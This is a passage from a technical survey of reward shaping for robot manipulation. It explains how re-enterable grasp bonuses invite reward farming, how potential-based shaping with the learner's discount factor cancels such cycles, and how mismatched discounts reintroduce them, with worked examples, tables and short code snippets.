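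The search found no measurements of agents repeatedly picking up plates to collect the bonus. This may be partly because *OvercookedV2* (2025), a revised version of the game, gives the bonus only for picking up a plate while a dish is cooking. Counters also fill up, which limits where agents can put plates down. The 2025 version does show that researchers still use bonuses of this kind.

### Robot arms

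There is little evidence from simulated or real arms. The search found no paper that measures an arm grasping and releasing, or lifting and dropping, to collect a bonus, but it was too limited to show that none exists. Nouri and colleagues observed a hovering gripper, but this was loitering rather than a grasp or lift cycle, and they did not count how often it happened.

Other papers describe precautions. *DexPBT* (2023), which uses simulated arms with many-fingered hands, limits the total reward for bringing the hand to the object and the object to its target. The stated purpose is to prevent agents from staying just short of the goal to keep collecting reward for being near it. The large success bonus in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* also guards against such loitering, and the cap on lift height in *GOTT* guards against throwing. These precautions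 show that designers thought the failures possible, perhaps after seeing them, but not how often trained agents fail in these ways.

In some well-known tasks, the robot either cannot repeat the cycle or gains no reward from it. *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulator for household robots, blocks the drop action in its picking task once the robot holds an object. In the Sawyer Lift task of *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020), the arm receives the largest of three values at every step: up to 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping and up to 0.5 for lifting. An arm that lets go receives at most 0.1 per step until it grasps again, so it loses reward with each release. Such designs may partly explain why measured cases are hard to find. Designers who see an arm repeatedly picking up and dropping a cube may also correct the reward and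 never publish the failure.

The nearest case on a robot arm is a stacking experiment in *Good Robot!*, in which Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to stack four cubes, with each action a complete push, grasp or placement. Their baseline reward gives 1 for every successful grasp and 1 for every successful placement, regardless of what has happened to the stack. An arm that took the top cube off and put it back would earn 2 each time, and a grasp that knocked the whole stack over would still earn 1. In theory, this reward favours leaving the stack unfinished. With a discount factor of 0.65, which Hundt and colleagues use in a later version of the reward, an endless series of successful actions is worth 1/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 2.9, while placing the last cube is worth 1 if the attempt ends there.

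They then changed the reward so that an action earns nothing if it reduces the height of the stack, and they reset the scene whenever this happened in training. This change contributed most to the improvement. The complete method, which also scales the reward by progress and keeps the arm from trying actions that are certain to fail, raised the success rate from 13 percent to 100 percent for stacks and to 99 percent for rows of four cubes.

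These results show that an arm rewarded for every successful grasp can still perform very poorly on the full task, but not that it repeated grasps to collect more reward. Hundt and colleagues describe the collapses as mistakes that undo earlier work, such as a grasp that topples the stack, rather than as a way of collecting reward. A baseline arm that never learned to protect the stack would also fail most of the time. The reset further complicates the comparison because it would interrupt a loop of unstacking and restacking even if the arm still earned its reward for the grasp.

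## Potential-based shaping and why it cancels cycles

A re-enterable bonus pays the robot for entering a stage and charges nothing for leaving it. Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which measures how far along the task that state is. On each step from s to the next state s′, the robot receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

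Progress raises the potential and earns reward. Undoing the progress lowers the potential and takes the reward back.

### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the choice of Φ. A designer who gave the highest potential to a cube lying on the floor would mislead the learner for a while, but the best policy would still put the cube in the tray.

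Klassen's conditions are that the task has finitely many states and actions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and F uses the same γ as the return. If γ is 1, every policy must also be certain to reach an end state eventually, and that end state must have zero potential and no reward after it. A real cube can lie in infinitely many positions, so it has infinitely many states, but the argument below needs only γ < 1 and a bounded Φ, meaning one whose magnitude never exceeds some fixed limit. The idea predates reinforcement learning as a field. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces an earlier form of the result to Porteus in 1975.

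### Why the shaping rewards add up to a constant

Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards add this much to its return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives +γΦ(s₁) from the first step and −γΦ(s₁) from the second. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after T steps only the two ends remain:

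γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. The discounted shaping rewards over an endless episode therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does. Since the robot does not choose its starting state, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This also holds on average when outcomes are random, because the cancellation occurs on every trajectory. If an episode ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains unless the final potential is zero, so endings need a separate rule.

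Klassen's slides give a different proof, which works one state at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

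Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal in the original task.

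### The grasp bonus as a potential

Let the potential Φ be 0 while the cube lies on the table, 1 while the gripper holds it and 2 while it is lifted, with γ = 0.99. Grasping gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and releasing gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The release comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.99 and the two rewards sum to zero. Under a raw bonus of 1 per grasp, the same pair gives a total of 1. If the robot repeated this two-step cycle forever, the discounted raw bonuses would total about 50, while the discounted shaping rewards would still total zero.

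The table returns to the run in which the gripper loses the cube and recovers it, now with raw bonuses of 1.

| Step | What happens | Φ afterwards | Raw bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand arrives at the cube | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fingers close on it | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Fingers hold it | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | Cube drops out | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 5 | Fingers close again | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
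| 6 | Arm raises it past 2 cm | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 7 | Arm holds it there | 2 | 0 | −0.02 |

The raw bonuses total 3 before discounting for the run with the drop, and 2 for a run without one. The discounted potential-based rewards total 2 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 1.86 for both runs if they end at the same step with the cube in the air, so the drop doesn't change the total shaping reward.

A robot that regrasps does lose time. In the earlier example with a success reward of 10, an extra regrasp raised the return from 8.18 to 8.30. If a potential replaces the bonus, shaping contributes equally to both plans, so the choice depends only on the success reward, which is worth 8.18 if the robot finishes at once and 7.40 if it regrasps first.

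### Which rewards are potential differences

By the telescoping formula, the discounted shaping rewards around a loop of T steps from state s back to s sum to (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if Φ(s) is. The small tremor that made the 2 cm lift test so easy to exploit is one such loop. A robot holding the cube at 1.9 cm has potential 1. Raising the cube past the mark gives a reward of 0.98 and lowering it again gives −1.01, for a discounted total of −0.0199. A robot that keeps still for those two steps gets the same total. With a negative potential both totals would be positive but still equal, so the tremor never earns more than waiting.

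Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn this comparison into an exact test. They borrow the physics term "conservative" for a reward that gives all infinite trajectories from the same state the same discounted sum. They prove that, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, a reward is conservative if and only if it is the potential difference of some bounded Φ. Under a conservative reward, two finite trajectories with the same start, end and number of steps therefore also have the same discounted sum.

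The raw grasp bonus fails this test. Grasping and releasing the cube earns 1 in two steps, while leaving it on the table for two steps earns 0. Both routes start and end in the same state, so no choice of Φ can reproduce the bonus. Jenner and colleagues show that comparing pairs of two-step routes is enough for this test whenever any two moves from a state can each be followed by one more move to a common state.

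Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. They claim in their abstract that any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made". So for each added reward that is not a potential difference, there is some task in which it leads to a suboptimal policy, but it need not do so in the task at hand. The raw bonus of 1 is not a potential difference, yet at γ = 0.95 the best policy in the running example still finishes. A designer can rely on that calculation if they know the loop length, the success reward and the discount factor, but needs a potential if they know none of them.

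The original converse assumed that the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, not even that the cube can't jump from the table to the tray in a single step. Jenner and colleagues showed that it still holds when the designer can rule out such jumps, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume instead that the designer knows the task. They characterise every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies for that task, a larger set than potential shaping alone.

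### Building a potential for a staged task

The ideal potential is the optimal value V*(s), the best return obtainable from state s. If Φ = V*, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and any worse action has a negative value, so the learner no longer has to look far ahead. Knowing V* would mean having already solved the task, but an estimate of it can be useful.

Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates in small grid worlds, where each move cost 1 and went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. For an agent that only had to reach the far corner, they used the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. A second grid is closer to robot manipulation, because the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of subgoals done and t an estimate of the number of steps to the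 goal, the potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The formula treats the five legs of the trip as equally long and places the agent halfway along its current leg. With t = 40, Φ starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −4 after the fourth. Ng and colleagues compared learning curves for this potential, a more finely tuned one and no shaping. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards, although results on small grids give little indication of how large the benefit would be on a robot.

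The agent in the flag world cannot lose a flag, whereas a gripper can lose a cube. The potential has to stay high for as long as the gripper holds the cube and fall when it lets go. If Φ were 1 only at the instant of grasping, the robot would have to pay the reward back one step later for keeping hold. For the cube task, a potential with distance terms inside each stage might read:

```
def closeness(a, b):            # 1 at contact, 0 from half a metre away
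    return max(0, 1 - distance(a, b) / 0.5)

def potential(s):
    if s.grasped and s.lifted:  # carry the cube to the tray
        return 2 + 0.8 * closeness(s.cube, s.tray)
    if s.grasped:               # raise it to the 2 cm mark
        return 1 + 0.8 * min(s.height / 0.02, 1)
    return 0.8 * closeness(s.hand, s.cube)

reward = task_reward + gamma * potential(next_s) - potential(s)
```

The factor 0.8 leaves a jump of at least 0.2 at each stage boundary, so closing the fingers always raises the potential above the highest value the robot can reach by hovering at the cube. If the robot drops the cube beside the tray, Φ falls from almost 2.8 to at most 0.8. Picking the cube up again restores Φ, and the program doesn't need to maintain a flag.

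Experiments with other staged rewards suggest that both the jumps and the distance terms are useful. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents rewarded only for stages learned late and with high variance on window-opening and button-pressing tasks. *FlowDPG* (2026) tests a real robot that has to open a small case, handle the contents and close it again. Without the progress term, the robot's stage coverage over the sequence ended at 80 percent. It ended at 76 percent without the bonus for completing a stage, because finishing a stage then earned hardly more reward than hovering near its end, and at 60 percent with only the final bonus. Neither reward is known to be potential-based, so the results are evidence about where to put the guidance, not about the theorem.

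*FlowDPG* also shows why the state sometimes needs to record what has already happened. A gripper holding the closed case looks much the same before the job as after it, and with only the final bonus, the policy often placed the case without opening it. A potential that depends only on the camera image would give both moments nearly the same value. Ng and colleagues avoided this problem by having the state record which flags the agent had already collected.

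The scale of the potential also affects learning. If Φ is zero once the task ends, the last step of the cube task gives a reward of at least 10 − 2.8 = 7.2. Multiplying the potential by five would leave the best policy unchanged, but the last step could then give 10 − 14 = −4, so a new learner would at first be penalized for succeeding. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives bounds that prevent this. When the learner's initial value estimates are zero, the potential should stay below the success reward.

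### Shaping as a different first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows what shaping does to a simple learner. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves that estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate. If both have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

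The grasp case shows why. Let α be 0.5. The shaped learner starts with every estimate at 0, and the unshaped learner starts at 0 for the table, 1 for the grasped state and 2 for the lifted state. When the gripper closes, the shaped learner receives 0.99 and its estimate for the grasped state is 0, so its error is 0.99. The unshaped learner receives nothing, but its estimate for the grasped state is 1, which is discounted to 0.99, so its error is also 0.99. Both raise their estimate for closing the fingers by 0.495. If the gripper then opens, both errors are −1 + 0.99 × 0.495, or about −0.51. The −1 is the shaping reward for the shaped learner and the subtracted starting estimate for the unshaped learner.

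The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most of the common rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between actions, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax, which makes actions with higher estimates more likely. The two learners therefore behave identically under any of these rules. For these learners, a potential acts as an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites, whereas a raw bonus is added again with every grasp.

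Shaping and initial estimates affect learning in the same way, so one can undo the benefit of the other. Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper reports a test on a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, Φ = V*. When every estimate started at 1, or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at zero worked quickly but took longer to become stable, and shifting the starting value by 0.01 fixed that. Under the ideal potential, the best action earns exactly zero, so an agent that starts at 1 overestimates every action and has to try them all. Starting at −1 makes the agent underestimate even mediocre actions, and it keeps repeating them because they earn more than it estimated.

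This may also explain a result in *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where robots learn a potential from successful runs. The paper compares four ways to label the state at step t of an n-step run, using a pair of door-opening and door-closing tasks. The labels γⁿ⁻ᵗ match the optimal value for a success reward of 1, but the later experiments used a straight line, t/n. With γⁿ⁻ᵗ, every step of a successful run earns a shaping reward of zero. With t/n and γ = 0.99, each of the first 99 steps earns a small positive reward, which a network with estimates near zero can learn from immediately.

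### How an unchanged optimum can be easier to find

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can help a learner find that policy in limited time by changing what it learns early on. With only the sparse reward, the learner gets no useful signal until it first succeeds by chance. With a potential, the first grasp already raises the estimated value of closing the fingers around the cube.

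Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the benefit of shaping in terms of the reward horizon, the delay before a learner can tell whether an action was good. A good potential shortens this delay, and in the extreme case, Φ = V*, the next reward alone identifies the best action. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, describe earlier hardware experiments that used this property to set the discount factor to zero, but needed a larger one when the estimated values were too inaccurate.

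A bad potential lengthens the search. Wiewiora points out that initial estimates below their true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic worlds, optimistic estimates keep that growth polynomial. In the earlier low-tray case, where pushing the cube is faster than lifting it, the staged potential above would draw the arm towards grasping first, so it might take a long time to discover pushing. But pushing would still have the higher return, which a one-time grasp bonus does not guarantee.

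For PPO, the algorithm behind most of the recent robot experiments, shaping acts on the learner's estimate V(s) of each state's value. PPO judges actions by errors of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s). Adding F turns this into

r + γ(V(s′) + Φ(s′)) − (V(s) + Φ(s)),

which is the error of an unshaped learner whose value estimate is V + Φ. The potential is a head start for the estimate, and it should be worth most where V would otherwise have little to learn from.

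### Evidence from robots

Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated running humanoid with ten controlled joints. The basic reward, for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, already gave feedback at every step. They added terms for upright posture, body height and leg alignment, either directly or as potential differences, and trained ten policies each way.

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly, but it made training more consistent. The variance between runs ended at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. It also tolerated badly chosen weights better. When Jeon and colleagues scaled each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal weight, direct shaping improved the shaping terms at the expense of running performance, while the results with potential-based shaping changed far less. The robot kept its body at an average height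 of 0.596 m with direct shaping, almost exactly the 0.60 m target, and at 0.639 m with potential-based shaping, which had guided its posture without forcing it to match the target.

The shaping term omits γ because training was unstable with it, which gives up the strict guarantee. The small gain in speed is unsurprising because the task gives such frequent feedback. A grasping task with a reward only at the end leaves more room for improvement.

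Later results on locomotion are mixed. In *MAPL* (2026), which learns rewards for walking robots from preferences, removing the potential difference slowed learning and lowered final performance on all four tasks. But adding it to two competing methods often destabilized their training or made it level off early, which *MAPL* attributes to poorly structured rewards in those methods.

Tests on simulated arms are closer to grasping. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained PPO agents on eight tabletop manipulation tasks from Meta-World+, using a success reward plus a potential computed from camera images. The agents solved most of the tasks only with a dense or shaped reward and never solved the assembly task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, report faster learning on arm tasks with a potential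 learned from a vision language model's comparisons of pairs of images.

*Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (Zhong and Lee, 2026) uses a potential to teach a robot to push objects into positions where it can grasp them. The potential rises as the object approaches any of a set of graspable poses, and the policy improved grasp success on a real Franka arm. The reward printed in the paper is the potential difference alone. In an endless episode, this would give every policy the same return, so the robot would learn nothing. In an attempt of T steps, the return still depends on the policy through γᵀΦ(s_T), so it is higher when the object ends up more graspable. That matches the paper's stated goal, but here the potential defines the task instead of speeding up the learning of another one.

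The benefit may also fade during training. *AtomicRL* (2026) tests rewards on LIBERO-LONG, a set of long manipulation tasks, starting from a deliberately weak policy. Dense rewards helped while successes were rare but helped less as the policy improved, so the paper's training method reduces the weight of the shaping term over time. Exact potential-based shaping would not need to be removed to preserve the best policy, but a learner with noisy estimates may still do better without the extra signal. With the paper's own learning algorithm, rewards for whole subtasks did better than finer-grained ones.

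None of this measures farming directly. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that potential-based shaping eliminates the risk of reward cycles, which is true of the optimal policy. It may not be true of trained agents, since some farmed Metoyer's capped reward, which is a potential difference with Φ = −D except for the missing γ.

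## How discounting weakens or restores the cancellation

A common shortcut is to give a bonus of Φ(next) − Φ(current), without the γ in front of the first term. A robot that grasps the cube and lets go then gains 1 and later loses 1. Because the learner discounts later rewards, the loss counts for slightly less than the gain and doesn't fully cancel it.

### What the missing γ leaves behind

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) splits the shortcut into two parts:

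Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is the correct shaping reward, which changes every policy's return by the same amount. The other term is a level reward, which gives the robot, at every step, a fraction 1 − γ of the potential of the state it enters (1 percent at γ = 0.99).

Let Φ be 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and let grasping and releasing take one step each. A robot that starts with the cube on the table and repeats this cycle for ever collects

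1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.50. The level reward gives the same total, because the robot earns 1 − γ on every other step. The table compares this with the alternatives at γ = 0.99.

| What the robot does for ever | Raw bonus of 1 | Shortcut | Correct shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cube on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps and releases it | 50.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grasps it and keeps hold | 1 | 1 | 0 |

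Under the shortcut, cycling earns more than idling, but holding the cube earns more than either, so the main danger is loitering. A robot that lets go of the cube loses reward because it gives up 1 now and recovers a discounted 1 later. The tremor around the 2 cm lift mark, which earned 49.3 under a raw bonus, now earns about 0.50 less than holding still.

Cycling can still earn more than holding the cube still if the robot cannot stay where the potential is highest. Suppose the potential is the cube's height in metres, and an arm that can reach a height of 0.5 m tosses the cube up to 1 m and catches it. The cube's average height during the flight is about 0.83 m, so repeated tossing earns a larger level reward than holding the cube at full reach.

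### When the robot never finishes

Suppose the robot has lifted the cube, so Φ = 2, and can finish at once for a success reward of 1. Success ends the episode, and the end state has zero potential. With correct shaping, finishing is worth 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Holding the cube up forever earns 2γ − 2 at every step, for a discounted total of −2. Finishing is therefore better by 1, the same margin as without shaping, where finishing earns 1 and holding earns 0.

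Under the shortcut, finishing is still worth −1, but holding now earns 2 − 2 = 0 at every step, so the best policy never finishes.

Raising the discount factor does not help. Suppose the success reward S comes after n steps and the potential stays at Φ until then. Under the shortcut, finishing is worth γⁿ(S − Φ) and holding is worth 0, so for any γ between 0 and 1 the robot should finish only if S is greater than Φ. The level reward is ten times smaller at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99, but the learner values it over a horizon ten times longer.

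The average reward from an attempt can be smaller than the potential even when the success reward is much larger. In the running example, the success reward is 10 and the potential in the earlier code never exceeds 2.8. But if only one attempt in ten succeeds and a failure ends the episode with no reward, an attempt is worth 1 on average, as in the case above. With Φ = 2, the shortcut favours holding the cube until the robot can place it more than one time in five.

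With negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal, the leftover term becomes a penalty at every step. This discourages waiting, but it can also make failure attractive. A robot 0.3 m from the goal has a potential of −0.3, so any ending that sets the potential to zero gives a reward of 0.3. Waiting forever is also worth 0.3 under correct shaping, but it is worth nothing under the shortcut, so there the robot gets more reward by failing at once than by waiting.

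Metoyer's capped reward also has a negative potential, and omitting γ gives regrabbing the key a small real value. At the fastest growth rate, all three needs would fill up within ten steps if the agent stood still, for a discounted return of about −2.1. The farming agents averaged −0.94. With γ included, farming and standing still would both have returned about 0.75. Omitting γ therefore made farming better than doing nothing, although solving the puzzle was better still.

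### The cost of holding on

Correct shaping penalizes loitering instead of rewarding it. A robot that holds the cube at potential Φ receives γΦ − Φ per step, which is a loss of (1 − γ)Φ. At γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 per step for Φ = 1 and 1 per step for Φ = 100.

At Φ = 100, releasing the cube brings an immediate penalty of 100, and holding it forever brings a penalty of 1 per step, which also sums to 100 after discounting. The penalty for holding therefore doesn't favor letting go, and the task reward determines which option is better. A learner can only learn that the two penalties are equal if it estimates the future ones correctly, and it has to do this by bootstrapping, which means using its own estimate of future reward in place of rewards it has not yet observed.

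In the running example, finishing directly is worth 8.18 and releasing and regrasping first is worth 7.40, a difference of 0.78. With a potential of 100 for the grasped state, the two values become −91.82 and −92.60. The difference is the same, but an estimate for the grasped state that is 1 percent too low is now enough to make the robot open its fingers. With a potential of 1, the same percentage error shifts the estimate by only about 0.07. Errors can also favour holding on, so a large potential makes the choice unreliable either way.

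Early in training, the robot has another reason to let go. If every estimate starts at zero, the −1 for each step of holding the cube soon pushes the estimate for holding below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. A learner that picks the highest estimate will then try those actions, including opening the fingers. With a small table of states, it learns not to open them again in a given state after one loss of 100, but an arm constantly encounters slightly different states, so it may need many drops to learn this.

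Even correct movements can earn a negative reward. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is positive, a rise of δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is positive only when the potential grows by more than about 1 percent per step. The staged potential in the earlier code grows too slowly while the robot carries the cube. Moving the cube 1 cm closer to the tray raises Φ by 0.016, but at Φ = 2 the rise has to exceed 0.020, so the step earns −0.004. Standing still earns −0.020, so the two actions are ranked correctly, but a learner whose value estimates start at zero initially lowers its estimates for both. Moving the hand 1 cm towards the cube before the grasp earns a positive reward because Φ is still below 0.8.

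### Choosing the scale and offset

Multiplying the potential by a constant doesn't solve this. It multiplies the required rise by the same amount, and it is limited by the end of the task. Müller and Kudenko want the final step into the goal to look better than the learner's starting estimate and a failed ending to look worse. If Q₀ is the starting estimate, r the reward on ordinary steps and S the success reward, this requires

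r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < S − (1 − γ)Q₀.

For the cube task with estimates starting at zero, Φ must lie between 0 and 10. With the shortcut, a Φ above 10 would also change the best policy from finishing to holding.

The offset is more flexible. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states raises every ordinary shaping reward by b. Müller and Kudenko recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

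which compensates for both the starting estimates and a constant reward per step. When r is zero, this amounts to subtracting Q₀ from the potential.

A test of the formula used a 25 × 25 grid with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, for each starting estimate, only the matching offset, of those tested, led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, some runs with the matching offset learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. With estimates starting at zero, this offset lowers the potential by 20, so reaching any end state earns about 20 extra reward. Some runs kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

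In two standard control problems with neural networks, the sign of the offset b mattered more than its exact size. Balancing a pole on a cart earns a reward of 1 per step, so b should be negative under the formula. Runs with b at or below zero learned faster and better than runs without shaping, while performance stayed close to zero in runs with a positive b. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step, b = 1 worked best, as predicted, and b = 0 was the only other value that solved the task reliably. Neither task involves grasping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in the idealised theory the shift only changes the return by a constant, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not describe how well a network learns.

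Any offset that fixes the carrying stage has a side effect. Lowering the cube potential by 1.4 adds 0.014 to every ordinary step. Each 1 cm of carrying towards the tray then earns a positive reward, but so does standing idle far from the cube before the grasp. When potentials are negative, small steps backwards can also earn a positive reward.

An exponential potential avoids this trade-off, and Müller and Kudenko used one in their main experiments. They scaled the original potential to run from 0 to 1 and raised 32 to that power. At γ = 0.99, a rise of 0.003 in the scaled potential is enough to earn a positive reward from any state, and standing still always earns a negative one. Moving the cube 1 cm towards the tray raises the scaled potential by 0.0057, so it now earns a positive reward. The new potential runs from 1 to 32, so a designer with a success reward of 10 would also have to divide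 the potential by about 4. The graspability potential that Zhong and Lee use for pushing objects is exponential in distance, so the distance an object must move per step to earn a positive reward is also the same everywhere.

### When shaping and learning use different discount factors

Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, repeat the condition that shaping must use the learner's own discount factor. If the shaping code uses g instead of the learner's γ, the leftover term is

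(g − γ)Φ(s′).

The shortcut is the case g = 1. The table shows other values of g for the robot that has lifted the cube and can finish immediately for a reward of 1. Finishing is worth −1 in every row.

| γ in the shaping code | γ in the learner | Leftover per step at Φ = 2 | Value of holding for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −2 | Finish |
| 1 | 0.99 | +0.02 | 0 | Hold |
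| 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.08 | −0.4 | Hold |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | −0.01 | −4 | Finish |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.08 | −10 | Finish |

A shaping discount that is too low causes a different failure. It penalises the robot for being in advanced stages, so the robot may be better off never starting. For example, suppose the last row applies with a success reward of 10, and the robot can lift the cube in one step but needs 100 more to place it. Success is worth 3.66 after discounting, but the leftover penalties add up to 5.07, so the best policy is to leave the cube on the table. For this robot, leaving the cube becomes the better choice when placing it takes more than about 80 steps.

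A mismatch of this size is easy to introduce by lowering the learner's γ in a configuration file and forgetting that the simulator has its own copy. Malysheva and colleagues trained their simulated runner at γ = 0.9. Shaping code that left γ out, or kept a default of 0.99, would have added about a tenth of the runner's potential to its reward at every step.

They also repeated each chosen action three times to save computation, which can cause an error in the shaping reward. The error occurs if the simulator sums the shaping rewards from all three steps while the learner discounts once per decision. At Φ = 2 and γ = 0.99, holding the cube then gives a shaping reward of −0.06 per decision instead of −0.02. Computing the potential only when the agent makes a decision removes the error.

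### Discount factors that change during training

Some methods deliberately change the learner's discount factor. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) starts with a low γ and shrinks the gap between γ and 1 by 2 percent every 250,000 steps. Learning was faster than with a constant γ of 0.99 in four of five video games and about the same in the fifth. At that rate, γ would take about 80 increases to go from 0.95 to 0.99. If the shaping code used a fixed γ of 0.99, it would reward loitering throughout that period, though by less after each increase.

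Shaping code that reads the current γ avoids this. Correct shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of a state whatever γ is, so the learner doesn't have to relearn that part of its estimates when γ changes. Learners that store old experience and reuse it need one more precaution, because a stored reward contains the γ of the day the program computed it. The program can store the two potentials instead:

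```
phi, next_phi = potential(s), potential(next_s)   # store with the step
shaping = learner.gamma * next_phi - phi          # compute at each update
```

*AdaGamma* (2026) modifies PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, to learn a discount factor that depends on the state. A fixed discount in the shaping code cannot match one that varies by state. The potentials still cancel if each shaping reward uses the discount that the learner applies to that step.

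The two discount factors can also be mismatched deliberately. In *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024), Koprulu, Li and colleagues trained a simulated Franka arm to push a puck into a slot, using a potential built from demonstrations and earlier practice at short pushes. The shaping term kept its final γ while the learner's discount factor rose steadily from 0 to the same value. At 0, the learner looks only one step ahead, so apart from the success reward, it moves to the next state with the highest potential. The learner therefore relies heavily on the potential while its own estimates are poor, and the guarantee returns once the two discount factors are equal.

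The schedule can reportedly speed up learning, but it did not clearly improve the final success rates. Agents that also reused the demonstrations as training data averaged 99, 76 and 95 percent on three versions of the task with the schedule, and 99, 77 and 94 percent without it. Agents that didn't reuse the demonstrations averaged 69, 76 and 95 percent with the schedule, and 88, 95 and 93 percent without it. The medians for this second group differ by at most one point with and without the schedule, so the lower averages come from a few failed runs out of ten.

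For grasping, a schedule that starts at zero would need a potential that rises during each stage. If Φ only jumps when the robot grasps or lifts the cube, a learner that looks one step ahead gets no guidance between the jumps.

### Progress rewards in published code

Published manipulation work uses both forms. Zhong and Lee write the reward with γ, as do Koprulu and colleagues. The *potential reward* in Stanford BEHAVIOR's simulator for household robots takes a potential function and a weight but no discount factor. The simulator's older documentation describes this reward as proportional to the difference in potential between time steps, which matches the shortcut. In that documentation, lower potentials are better, and the example is the distance to the goal. In the sign convention used here, that distance becomes a negative potential, so the missing γ would leave a small penalty for being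 far away rather than a reward for staying near the goal.

These few cases don't show how common each form is, and a program may not follow the printed formula. One can check the program directly by having the robot hold the cube still for one step and printing the shaping reward. At Φ = 2 and γ = 0.99, the correct form gives −0.02 and the shortcut gives 0.

The shaping rewards over an episode should be summed with the learner's own discount factor γ, and the total should equal γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) on every trajectory of T steps. An undiscounted sum is misleading. Under the shortcut, it is exactly zero around any loop, so the faulty version appears correct, while the correct form appears to lose 2.8 when the robot holds the cube at Φ = 2 for 140 steps. A positive reward on one step of a loop is not a sign of a fault either, since, as Bahrpeyma notes, single steps can earn a positive reward even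 when the loop as a whole gives no advantage.

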